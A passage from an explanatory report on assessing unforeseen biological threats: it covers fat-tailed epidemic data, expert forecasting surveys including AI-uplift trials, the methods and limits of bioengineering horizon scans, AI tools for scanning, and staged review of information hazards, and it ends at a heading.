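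The shape of the tail is still in dispute. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) fitted the same 72 epidemics with a log-normal distribution, which also produces some enormous events but has a finite average. The log-normal fitted the data well, and simulated data drawn from it showed the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of a power law. The estimated power-law exponent also kept rising as Corral limited the fit to larger and larger epidemics, whereas it should level off if the tail is a true power law. The power law did about as well as the log-normal only among the 21 largest epidemics.

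In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues used a record of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They measured deaths per year as a share of the world's population and found an exponent of 0.71. They also found that the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold, so the yearly chance of one as intense as the 1918 influenza ranged from 0.27 to 1.9 percent across periods. The 3/n rule assumes that the yearly chance is constant, which is a poor assumption even for natural disease.

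In a conference abstract from the same year, Marani and colleagues extended their curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity, and estimated that one would now occur at least once every 12,000 years on average. Their record covers about 350 years and contains nothing close to that, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the shape they assumed for the curve's tail, which Corral questions.

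All these data describe epidemics that were, as far as anyone knows, mostly natural. Engineered ones might be worse because, as Snyder-Beattie points out, evolution does not select pathogens for killing people, but a weapons designer might. The historical figures could also be too pessimistic, since many of the worst plagues came before antibiotics, and Marani and colleagues stopped at 1945 to exclude the effects of modern vaccines and treatments.

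Historical frequencies are even harder to apply to engineered threats. The rate at which diseases jump from animals to people is no guide to how often laboratories have serious accidents or how many people want to cause an epidemic. Tables of human epidemics also contain nothing comparable to a danger to many species at once, such as mirror bacteria. The historical data therefore cannot provide a probability for engineered threats, but they do show that disease can cause losses far above the average. A planner would need a good reason to assume that losses from engineered threats have a thin tail.

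### Comparing the lists of two panels

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and fishing again. If 40 percent of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40 percent of all the fish. A planner could apply this method, called capture-recapture, to lists of concerns from two groups of experts. Horizon scans, which are structured searches for developments not yet widely recognised, produce such lists. Examples include the 2017 and 2020 scans of bioengineering.

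In an invented example, one panel names 40 concerns and another, working separately, names 30. Twelve concerns are on both lists, so the first panel found 12 of the second panel's 30, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all the concerns that exist, the total is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. Between them the panels named 58 different concerns, which leaves 42 that neither named.

If 24 concerns were on both lists instead, the estimated total would fall to 40 × 30 / 24, or 50. The panels would have named 46 of them, so only four would seem to be missing.

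The second result looks much better, and the panels may have found nearly everything. But they may also have missed the same concerns because their members trained in the same departments and read the same reports. The formula assumes that a concern on the first list is no more likely than any other to appear on the second. If the panels think alike, this assumption fails and the formula underestimates how many concerns both missed. For example, two panels drawn from the 2019 workshop on mirror bacteria might have agreed closely about the risks of synthetic cells, but neither would have included an immunologist.

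Panels that differ too much can also push the estimate up. A group of chemists and a group of ecologists may list few of the same concerns because each looks only at its own field. Somebody must also decide when two differently worded entries describe the same concern. If that person rejects two of the 12 matches in the first example, the estimated total rises from 100 to 120.

Software engineers use the same method to estimate how many faults remain in a program after several reviewers have inspected it separately. They can later check the estimate against the faults that testers and users find, but biosecurity planners have no similar way to check theirs.

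Some concerns are also much easier to think of than others. Any two panels will name the famous ones, which again raises the overlap and makes the estimate of missed concerns too low. The calculation also leaves out any danger that nobody could recognise with present knowledge, because it cannot appear on either list. The 42 unseen concerns are better understood as ones that further, similar panels would name, and many would be unknown knowns. The method also counts every concern equally. If the harm has a fat tail, a single missing concern could matter more than all 46 on the lists.

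### Asking experts for a number

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests. The survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article reposted by Wish Pittsburgh. The institute asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and the median expert answered 0.3 percent.

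The institute then asked how that figure would change if AI reached certain levels of ability. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most respondents expected this to happen after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done it by April 2025. The median was 1.25 percent if AI gave many non-experts advanced laboratory abilities. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also added safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

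Individual answers differed widely in the institute's next survey, part of a project that began in August 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists were asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak (accident or attack) in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The median had not moved towards 1.5 percent, although AI had by then passed the virology test. The two surveys asked different people, so this comparison is only suggestive.

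The same respondents predicted the outcome of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to try a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the other group would complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Among the 65 people who answered a second survey after seeing the results, the median estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

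Forecasters thus underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in the laboratory. Superforecasters predicted the trial's results most accurately and virologists least accurately, though both groups were small. The drop to 0.2 percent is not conclusive, because the trial used models from the summer of 2025 and AI has improved a great deal since. Respondents said they would raise the figure to 0.7 percent if a later trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

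Experts disagree even more about extinction. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters gave a median probability of 1 percent to a catastrophe from natural pathogens by 2100, and specialists in biological risk gave 0.85 percent. For extinction caused by engineered pathogens, the specialists' median was 1 percent, a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.01 percent.

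Snyder-Beattie's estimate is higher than either. In the 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours asked him for the chance "within our lifetimes" of a biological catastrophe so severe that everyone leaving home would want to wear a respirator. For a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19, he cited an estimate by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, of about 50 percent within 25 years. He put the chance of a catastrophe that would threaten human survival at 1 to 3 percent, and later called this a chance of extinction. These are one person's figures, and he did not derive them from a model.

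He also said he had once put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria alone at 1 to 2 percent. He thought scientists' near-unanimous decision not to make them had cut the risk by a factor of two to four, perhaps to 0.25 percent. The earlier figure is about as large as his present total for all biological threats. If he was roughly right, an estimate made before anyone investigated mirror bacteria could have missed a large part of the risk.

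The surveys have the same kind of gaps. Most respondents presumably thought about pathogens and attackers they already knew of, and nobody can tell how much they added to their estimates for unknown ones. The questions about 2028 cover only that year and leave out most damage to ecosystems, and an epidemic with 100,000 deaths counts the same as one with 100 million.

A median can also obscure the highest estimates. If five forecasters answered 0.005, 0.05, 0.3, 1 and 5 percent, the median would be 0.3 percent but the mean would be about 1.3 percent. A planner who weighted all five equally when calculating expected loss would use the mean.

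### Should planners use probabilities at all?

Some critics think that planners should not put probabilities on such threats. A probability has to refer to a defined event, and nobody can define an unforeseen threat before it appears. An attacker can also switch methods once a defence is in place, so the chance of an attack is not fixed in the way the chance of a flood is. And a figure such as 0.3 percent can be quoted without the 200-fold range around it and mistaken for a measurement.

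It will also take a long time to check these numbers against experience. If 2028 passes without a human-caused epidemic, that will fit a forecast of 0.03 percent about as well as one of 1 percent. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 1,000 years without such an epidemic to rule out an annual risk above 0.3 percent. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, similarly noted that checking predictions of rare events against the past reveals little about their accuracy (cited in Righetti 2025, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), based on a workshop, also lists checking estimates of AI risk against real outcomes as an unsolved problem.

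A 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar estimated a 50 percent chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. An estimate worded this way means little, because it combines four kinds of weapon and doesn't specify how many people would die.

Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, still favours numbers, together with a written account of the threat. One reason is that forecasts are clearer than much of the literature on terrorism, which a critic had called "rather vague and imprecise". Two experts can also use numbers to find which assumption they disagree about. To estimate the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, Righetti broke the problem into six parts, such as how many people have the necessary skills. The estimate was 0.15 percent, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. The top of that range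 is 70 times the bottom even though the scenario has a known cause, and nobody can break an unforeseen threat into parts this way.

The critics are right about a single figure for all unforeseen threats, but their case is weaker against using a range to test a particular decision. A government could ask whether a measure would be worth its cost if the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic were 0.005 percent, and if it were 1 percent. If such an epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the expected deaths would be five a year at the lower chance and 1,000 at the higher, and larger epidemics would raise both figures. If the measure is worth its cost in both cases, the government can decide without first settling the experts' disagreement. If it is worth its cost only near the top of the range, the decision depends on a judgement that nobody can yet check, and officials should say so when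 they announce it.

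## Running a horizon scan

A government can search for unforeseen threats even if it cannot quantify them. In a horizon scan, an organiser asks a few dozen specialists what emerging developments they have noticed, and the group cuts the answers down to a list short enough for an official or a funder to read.

Two scans of bioengineering give enough detail to follow the procedure step by step. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) reported the first, and *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) reported the second. Half of the second scan's 38 participants had also taken part in the first.

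### The Delphi method

Both scans build on the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND devised in the 1950s. An organiser puts the same questions to a group of experts, who answer separately. The organiser then shows everyone the answers, without names, and asks them to answer again. People can change their minds without embarrassment, and nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in public. Some versions continue until the group agrees.

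The bioengineering scans used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which is derived from Delphi. Participants score the issues privately, discuss them openly, and then score them privately again, without having to agree.

Critics of Delphi say that it confuses opinion with prediction and makes results look more precise than they are. Wintle and colleagues accept that trend analysis would probably do better where past data exist, but there are no tidy data on the future of a whole field. They also cite evidence that Delphi groups forecast better than ordinary meetings do. But participants in these scans judge how "suitable" an issue is for the list, and later events can't show whether that judgment was right, as they can with a forecast. Wintle and colleagues say only that they believe the benefits also apply to horizon scans.

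### The steps in order

In 2017 the organisers first asked for issues in biological engineering that could substantially affect global society within about 20 years. They also had to decide how broad an "issue" should be. Broad topics tend to score well because they contain many smaller ones, but most people have already heard of them and they are too vague to act on. The organisers therefore sent round one example topic at five levels of breadth. Research that people could misuse was too broad, a single symposium about it was too narrow, and changes in the rules for one contested kind of experiment were about right.

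The organisers then recruited participants. The first scan, in 2017, had 27, all based in the UK or the US, with backgrounds in science, engineering, social science, industry and security. For the second, six organisers chose 38 people from six continents. Each participant wrote short summaries of two to five issues, and those in the first scan also asked their colleagues for suggestions. After merging duplicates, the organisers had 70 issues in the first scan and 83 in the second.

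Next, each participant privately scored every issue out of 1,000 for its combined plausibility, novelty and impact. Because some people score generously and others use only a narrow range, the organisers converted each score to a z-score, which is the score minus that person's average, divided by the standard deviation of their scores. For a participant whose scores average 500, a z-score of 2 corresponds to a 600 if the standard deviation is 50, and to a 900 if it is 200. The organisers averaged each issue's z-scores and kept roughly the top half, which left 34 issues in 2017 and 41 in the second scan.

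Before the 2017 scan's workshop, each participant researched three or four of the surviving issues, generally ones that someone else had proposed and that were outside their own specialism. In the second scan, every issue had at least two of these researchers, who were called "cynics". At that scan's workshop, the group discussed each issue for about ten minutes, and its proposer could not speak until at least three others had.

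Participants then scored the issues again. In the second scan, 11 of the final 20 issues had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round of scoring, including four of the final top five. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that the discussion was effective. The discussion probably did change minds, but only 25 of the 38 participants could attend the workshop, so some of the movement may have come from a change in who voted. A large shift also does not show that the second ranking was better.

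Both groups published 20 issues without ranking them, because the top scores were close together. They divided the issues into those that would matter most within five years, in five to ten years, or later.

### The UK exercise of 2019

Many of the same organisers used similar methods to draw up research questions for the British government. Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues (2021) explain in *80 questions for UK biological security* that the government's 2018 Biological Security Strategy had not specified what research it needed. They invited 59 experts, and 41 agreed to take part. Most came from universities, but the group also included people from five government agencies, one person from business and one parliamentarian.

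Each participant submitted between 5 and 25 questions. Together they consulted another 168 people, 60 of whom supplied questions directly, and the full list had 450 questions. Thirty-two participants then voted for the best tenth of the questions in each subject they knew well enough to judge. At a one-day workshop in July 2019, 35 participants sorted the leading questions into gold, silver and bronze. The group had 80 gold questions before its final session, in which it demoted 11 and promoted 11 others.

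| | 2017 scan | 2020 scan | UK exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27, from the UK and US | 38, from six continents | 41, who consulted 168 others |
| First list | 70 issues | 83 issues | 450 questions |
| List before the final choice | 34 | 41 | 173 |
| Published | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Method of choice | Average of private scores | Average of private scores | Votes, then discussion and a final majority vote |

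The participants knew that unforeseen threats were a problem. Their 80 questions include one about what mechanisms exist for "recognizing and dealing with the unknowns in biological security" and another about how to protect against infectious diseases that nobody has yet identified. But the organisers accepted only questions that a realistic research project could answer with facts, so the result is a good list of known unknowns. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that they took no specific steps to find neglected questions that might matter more, and that nobody in the group specialised in laboratory safety or antibiotic resistance.

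### Whether the scans caught mirror organisms

Mirror organisms appear on neither bioengineering scan's list of 20 issues, and none of the 80 UK questions mentions them. The second bioengineering workshop met in October 2019, eight months after synthetic biologists had made mirror bacteria a favourite project at the American workshop that had no immunologists. Someone may still have proposed them, because about 50 issues in the first scan and 60 in the second were cut before publication.

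The 2017 list contains the entry nearest to the later concern about mirror bacteria, which it partly resembles. Wintle and colleagues warned that microbes whose genetic code scientists have partly rewritten, and which their designers meant to keep separate from natural life, could become ecological competitors without proper controls. In another entry, they argued that lists of named organisms were becoming less useful because the danger comes from what an organism does.

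Wintle and colleagues also explain that they left out some topics because they were too improbable, too difficult or too far off. They gave the example of xenobiology, the attempt to build living things with a chemistry not found in nature, which would include mirror organisms. They recognised that such topics can make good horizon-scanning issues for those same reasons, and suggested a separate process for them.

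A related subject did appear in a later scan, led by the Cambridge zoologist William Sutherland, who had also worked on the three earlier exercises. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, published in December 2025, 26 panellists reduced 96 issues to 15, including the unknown effects of mirror biomolecules. The entry concerns molecules rather than bacteria, and it came a year after 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria. It may have introduced some conservationists to the subject, but biosecurity specialists already knew about it.

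### Why the second list differed from the first

Few of the 2017 issues reappeared in 2020, and those that did had changed. Kemp and colleagues give three reasons. They had widened the definition of bioengineering, though they say this explains only two of the new entries. Half of the participants were new, and the group came from more countries and had a higher proportion of social scientists. The science had also advanced. For example, all the research behind the entry on electronic probes that imitate brain cells dated from the previous three years.

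They do not estimate how much each reason contributed. The scoring system was probably a fourth reason, because participants gave credit for novelty, and issues published in 2017 were no longer new. An issue's disappearance from the list therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it has become less important.

The report on the second scan also gives figures on novelty. Participants in both scans said whether they had heard of each issue before. In the second scan, an issue on the short list was familiar to 70.5 percent of participants on average, and an issue on the final list to 69 percent. These issues could still be new to a minister or a research funder, so the scan was well suited to finding unknown knowns, but there is little sign that it found anything specialists had missed.

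The organisers had tried to get stranger suggestions. They secretly asked two participants to act as devil's advocates and propose more speculative issues, and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Six of the first pair's nine issues reached the short list, compared with about half of all issues, and four of those six reached the final list. With only nine issues, luck could explain much of this success. The suggestions were also fairly familiar, since 68 percent of participants had heard of them.

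### How an average loses a minority warning

Suppose 20 people score issues out of 100. All of them give the first issue 60, so its mean is 60. Three people give the second issue 100 and the other seventeen give it 40, so its mean is 49. If the cut-off is 50, the group keeps an issue that nobody feels strongly about and drops one that three people gave the highest possible score. Those three may be wrong, or they may be the only participants who know the relevant biology.

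Z-scores do not solve this, because the organisers still average them. For the 2017 scan, Wintle and colleagues measured agreement among participants on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that everyone ranks the issues in the same order, and found 0.15. They call this substantial and highly significant. It is statistically significant, since chance alone would hardly ever produce it, but it is far from consensus. The median correlation between two participants' rankings was only 0.11, so the averages hid many differences of opinion.

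A simple remedy is to keep any issue that at least three people score above 90. This would save the second issue in the example, but it would also let in some false alarms. Suppose a panel of 20 scores 70 issues, none of which deserves attention, and each person has a 5 percent chance of scoring any given issue above 90. The chance that three or more people do so for the same issue is about 7.5 percent, so the rule would keep about five of the 70. If each person's chance is 10 percent, it would keep about 23. Requiring four high scores would reduce the five false alarms to about one, but it would also drop the second issue in the example, which only three people backed.

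At ten minutes each, five false alarms would add less than an hour to a workshop, and 23 would add almost four hours. The rule therefore wastes fairly little time when the group is deciding what to discuss. It wastes more when the group is choosing the final list, because officials will have to spend time on every false alarm that survives. The calculation assumes that people make their mistakes independently, but three colleagues who share an enthusiasm could get any item they favoured through. A generous scorer would also trigger the rule more often than a strict one, which the group could prevent by giving each person two or three "must discuss" votes.

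Wintle and colleagues had a safeguard of this kind. Before they settled the short list, participants could keep issues that were about to drop out, and they kept two. The final choice depended almost entirely on average scores. A scan could also publish the spread of scores for each issue, with a few sentences from anyone who strongly disagreed with the majority.

### Choices that decide what a scan can find

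#### Disciplines

A panel's membership limits which issues it can suggest. Organisers usually recruit people they know, and asking participants to consult colleagues extends the search only to the participants' own contacts. Panel members who think alike may also take their agreement as a sign that they have missed nothing. Both bioengineering scans had outsiders research each issue, which helps, but only with issues that somebody has already proposed. The case of mirror bacteria suggests inviting immunologists and ecologists to a synthetic biology scan from the start, even if their own work has nothing to do with engineering organisms.

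Participants also do not always raise issues from their own discipline. The 2017 participants worked more on food, farming and the environment than on health, yet their final list leaned towards medicine. Wintle and colleagues suggest that this reflects the importance society places on human health and the money spent on it. A panel with several ecologists might therefore still produce few ecological warnings, unless the organisers reserve places on the list for them.

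#### Time horizon

Participants in the 2017 scan met in 2016, so their 20-year limit fell in 2036. The estimates that WHO and RAND gave in 2026 would put mirror bacteria at or beyond that limit, but public funders were supporting the research by 2019. A funder who wants to influence a line of research should ask when the important decisions about it will be made, which may be decades before the research could do any harm.

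A longer horizon brings in more speculation, and specialists become less able to judge what is plausible. One solution, which Wintle and colleagues half suggested, is to run a separate scan for remote possibilities, so that its participants don't have to weigh a strange idea against something that might need a new regulation next year.

#### Novelty or importance

When a single score combines plausibility, novelty and impact, readers cannot tell why an issue scored badly. Wintle and colleagues left out the extreme risks from small malicious groups because specialists had already discussed them widely, and left out xenobiology because it seemed remote. Both decisions suited a list of emerging issues, but an official could easily misread the list as a ranking of the most serious dangers.

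Kemp and colleagues considered scoring the three qualities separately, but decided against it because it would give participants more work for little extra information, and because they wanted to compare the results with those of 2017. For unforeseen threats, the extra information seems worth having. Organisers could then pick out every issue with a very high score for impact and a low one for plausibility, and ask a few people to check whether the low score is right. When the worst events cause most of the expected harm, those issues matter more than their average scores suggest.

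#### Frequency

Wintle and colleagues suggested repeating their scan about every two years, while Kemp and colleagues planned to repeat theirs every three. The conservation scan is annual, and its list for 2026 was the 17th. The brain-probe entry suggests that a gap of more than three years would be risky, because a whole line of research can appear in that time. But each round takes weeks of participants' attention, and a tired panel may start to repeat itself.

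A permanent organiser would make it easier to repeat scans. In *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry*, Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues (2022) told the UK government that their group had run 26 scans on various subjects. They wanted a national biosecurity body to make regular scanning one of its core activities. Such a body could also keep the discarded issues and score them again in the next round, which nobody did for the 1992 warning about mirror organisms.

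### Which issues came true

Neither bioengineering group has published a full assessment of its list, and in 2020 Kemp and colleagues described a systematic review of accuracy as future work, though they reported progress on several of the 2017 issues. Researchers had increased a crop plant's growth by about 20 percent in the field by improving its photosynthesis, and companies were adapting vaccine technologies developed for other diseases to COVID-19. But Kemp and colleagues selected these examples and did not review all 20 issues.

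Another of their examples is the birth of the first genome-edited babies. Human genome editing and its possible abuse were on the 2017 list, a year before He Jiankui announced the births, but the news still came as a surprise. Nobody appears to have used the scan to find out whether such an experiment was under way.

The record looks better in other fields. Kemp and colleagues cite a review of a long-term Delphi exercise on health in which 14 of 18 predictions proved accurate. They also say that conservation scans identified microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before the public took notice. When the conservation team looked back at its 2016 list, artificial intelligence had become part of routine conservation work faster than expected, and international agreements had partly averted unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, according to Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape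 conservation in the next 10 years* (2025). The fishing example shows that accuracy is a difficult test, because a warning that leads governments to prevent the harm will later look like a false alarm.

These reviews also start from what was on the lists. A score of 14 out of 18 doesn't account for important developments that the panel never mentioned, which matter most for unforeseen threats. To measure the omissions, a reviewer would have to independently list what turned out to matter over the decade and check how much of it the scan had included. The UK group seems to have recognised the gap in its own field, because one of its 80 questions is how successful horizon scanning has been at predicting and managing invasive species.

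### What AI can add

AI already does some of the reading. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto et al., 2025) describes a British public health team that in 2018 spent half of each day searching nearly a hundred online sources for rumours of disease. The UK Health Security Agency has since used language models to go through reports from a news database covering more than 100 languages, remove duplicates and record which disease or symptom each report describes, where and when. This is outbreak early warning, which detects events that have already happened and been reported.

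Spotting new scientific developments early is harder. In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems could recognise new lines of research before they became prominent. They took 25 AI topics that were well established by 2024 and searched the earlier literature for problems and methods that had been obscure a few years before and then grew quickly. After two of the researchers checked the results, 66 early signals remained. Seven AI systems then received the name of each topic and had to list at least ten early signals for it, without using anything published after 2023.

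In its first ten guesses, the best system found 18.5 percent of the signals. The best F1 score, which combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of signals found, was 10.1 percent. This score understates performance, because a system that must make ten guesses on a topic with only two signals will score 33 percent even if it finds both. It also counts many reasonable guesses as wrong. Two people judged a sample of 100 "wrong" guesses without seeing the answers, and one found 57 plausible and the other 49.

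In other ways the test was easier than real scanning. The systems were told which topics would become important, and some had probably been trained on later papers. More searching did not reliably help. One system found 6.6 percent of the signals without searching, 18.2 percent with eight rounds of searching, and 10.4 percent with unlimited searching. Zhou and colleagues conclude that telling a real signal from a similar-looking one is harder than obtaining the papers. Their test covers only AI research, and newer models may do better.

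Human panels have not taken the same test, so it does not show whether they are better than AI at spotting early signals, but they have access to different information. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* notes that automated searches are systematic and broad but depend on well-chosen keywords. Experts can report things not yet online, including issues that have no established keywords. A biologist may know that a colleague has changed research direction, or that a rival laboratory has just hired a chemist, months before either leads to a paper.

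Organisers can also ask a chatbot to imagine a panel of experts. Miles and colleagues tried this in 2023, asking what kind of organism would cause future pandemics. The real Brazilian panel overwhelmingly chose viruses, while the chatbot's imaginary one gave many more votes to bacteria. The chatbot was only drawing on what people had said before, so adding its votes to the real panel's would count old opinions as new evidence. Miles and colleagues instead treat its answer as a reason for the experts to re-examine their own views.

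AI may be able to identify a threat that nobody has described if the relevant facts have been published. A system that searched old journals could have found the 1992 warning about mirror organisms, and a model that also had access to the immunology and ecology literature might have connected it with that warning. AI could probably help most with unforeseen threats by making such connections. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Miles and colleagues test that ability. A fair test would use a model trained only on papers from before a known warning, so that the answer was not in its training data. AI will not have access to facts that exist only in laboratories and conversations until somebody provides them.

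Organisations are already using these tools, but O'Keefe, Eastaugh and Marshall (2026) point out in *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning* that no reporting standard has been designed for the purpose. Readers of a published scan may therefore be unable to tell which issues came from a person and which from a model, or whether a model discarded any before a person saw them. Knowing what was discarded matters more for unforeseen threats, because a filter trained to remove irrelevant material could easily remove an unfamiliar warning.

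## Investigating an unfamiliar danger without spreading it

A horizon scan may turn up an idea that would be alarming if it were true. To find out whether it is true, somebody has to explain it to experts, gather evidence and write down the reasoning. If the danger is real, more people learn about a way to cause harm at each of these steps.

### Inventing threats and checking existing ideas

Richard Moulange told 80,000 Hours that AI might enable threats worse than any yet seen, then warned, "We must not go looking for them." James Smith's advice to be on the lookout need not conflict with this, because "looking" can mean trying to invent new ways to cause harm, running experiments to see whether a suspected danger is real, or assessing an idea that is already in a journal or a grant application. Moulange's warning makes most sense against inventing such threats, or building them to see whether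 they work. Smith was talking about checking an idea already in circulation.

In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research*, Esvelt, who began the investigation of mirror life, uses a numerical example to argue against searching for animal viruses that could cause a human pandemic. Suppose that one such virus has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching people naturally this century, and that finding it would let health authorities prevent this with certainty. The discovery then prevents 0.01 pandemics on average. If publishing the evidence creates a 1 percent chance each year that somebody uses it to start a pandemic, the expected number of deliberate pandemics over the century is one, 100 times as many as the discovery prevents.

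Both probabilities are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on the chance of misuse. At 0.01 percent a year, the harm and the benefit would balance. Esvelt also assumes that the finder publishes, because health authorities cannot act on evidence they have not seen. His argument is still a good reason not to search for dangers for their own sake, since searching creates one risk to prevent another that might never have arisen.

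The argument is much weaker for a project that somebody is already funding, because any danger will arise whether or not anyone assesses it. If everyone had refused to consider the dangers of mirror bacteria in 2019, the researchers would have carried on with their work.

In practice the two activities overlap, because a reviewer who asks how a project could go wrong may have to imagine a harm that nobody has described. Reviewers can limit the overlap by starting from a real project or publication and stopping once they know enough to decide what to do about it. For example, a reviewer who concludes that a funder should not support some work doesn't need to find the most effective way to misuse it. Moulange and Smith could probably both accept a policy like that.

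In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that military discoveries tend to leak, so a country that pushes ahead with research may end up having its own inventions used against it. This is a reason for caution about secret defensive research, which some governments might justify by arguing that hostile states will search for new dangers anyway, so defenders should search first.

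### How true information can do harm

Bostrom defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguishes several kinds. A blueprint for a nuclear bomb is a data hazard. The general idea that splitting atoms could power a bomb is an idea hazard, because a capable team can work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws an adversary's attention to information that is already public. An adversary has many ways to do harm and does not know which would work best, so a published list of a country's worst vulnerabilities saves a lot of searching.

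*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japanese officials concluded that those powers thought the weapons were useful, and Japan developed and used its own. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological programme. In both cases, learning that somebody else took the weapons seriously was enough to cause harm, without anyone revealing a technique.

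Scientists can often discuss the danger of a known pathogen in general terms and withhold the details. That approach may fail for an unforeseen threat, because there may be no sensitive data to protect and the general description may be the most hazardous part.

Trying to keep a danger secret can draw attention to it. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea make it look valuable, and that *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after the government tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues think secrecy is especially likely to backfire when it is attempted late. In September 2011 a Dutch virologist told a conference in Malta that he had made a dangerous bird flu virus able to spread between mammals. A US advisory board later recommended against publishing his paper and a similar one from another laboratory. Anyone following the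 long public argument afterward could learn which experiments the experts found most worrying.

Bostrom also describes a hazard to investigators' reputations. Some topics attract cranks, so good researchers avoid them, and important questions go unanswered. Smith told 80,000 Hours that he was nervous before the mirror-life article appeared, because people might have dismissed it as science fiction. Experts may be more willing to examine an odd idea if they can do so privately at first.

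### When defenders are kept in the dark

In 2013 a group of researchers reported what they thought was a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise. Because there was no treatment, the journal agreed to their request to publish without putting the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database. But as Lewis and colleagues point out, withholding the sequence also severely limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. Other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium. Their results, published in 2016, showed that the toxin was less novel than first reported and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. The original researchers had tried to act responsibly, but withholding the sequence made it harder for anyone to discover the mistake.

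Lewis and colleagues think that at least limited disclosure might have been better in that case, because the worst plausible outcome was a new weapon for terrorists, not a global catastrophe, and defenders had a lot to gain. They set a higher bar for disclosing the Australian mousepox result, which might have helped someone make vaccine-resistant smallpox. Experts disagreed about whether to publish that result. The Australian government favoured publication, partly because another team might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Some specialists later credited the paper with encouraging work on smallpox drugs.

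The right amount of openness also depends on who the adversaries are. If they are few and highly skilled, they have probably already found anything that is easy to find, so defenders can share it widely at little extra risk. If they are many and unskilled, even an obvious idea may be one that most of them would never have had on their own. Lewis and colleagues therefore advise asking how much the information would help each side, then releasing it in the way that gives defenders the greatest advantage.

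### A review in four stages

An investigator can limit most of the risk by telling only a few people at first, and telling more only if the initial review doesn't rule out the concern. The table shows one way to do this, based partly on how the mirror-life investigation proceeded.

| Stage | Who knows | Main question | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential check | Two or three people | Is the danger plausible, and is anyone working towards it? | Close the file or recruit critics |
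| Attempt to refute | Perhaps ten experts from different disciplines | What is wrong with the argument? | Close the file or continue |
| Decision on experiments | The critics and a funder or regulator | Which missing facts can researchers safely establish? | Approve some studies, or none |
| Decision on disclosure | The same group, with security advice | Who needs to know, and how much? | Publish, share with some people, or withhold |

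Suppose a funder receives 1,000 worrying ideas over several years and 10 of them are real dangers, which matches Smith's one in a hundred. The first check catches 90 percent of the real dangers and wrongly passes 10 percent of the other 990 ideas, so 9 real dangers and 99 false alarms go forward. Only one in 12 of these 108 ideas is a real danger, even though the check is right 90 percent of the time. A funder who issued a public warning about all 108 would be wrong in 99 cases and would soon lose the public's trust.

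If the second stage is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first stage's, about 8 real dangers and 10 false alarms remain, so nearly half of the remaining ideas are real dangers. A third such stage would leave about 7 of the original 10 real dangers and about one false alarm. Each added stage makes a warning more credible but also discards more real dangers, so the funder should keep the rejected files and reopen them when the science changes.

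The order of the stages also saves work. If a first check takes two person-days and a full review takes 40, checking all 1,000 ideas and fully reviewing 108 of them takes 6,320 person-days. Fully reviewing all 1,000 would take 40,000 person-days and expose every idea to many more people.

These results depend on the assumed share of real dangers. If only one idea in 1,000 is real, the first check passes about 100 false alarms and probably the one real danger. After the second stage, only about one in 13 of the remaining ideas is real. Nobody knows the true share, so an idea that passes the second stage should be investigated further before any announcement.

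#### The first check

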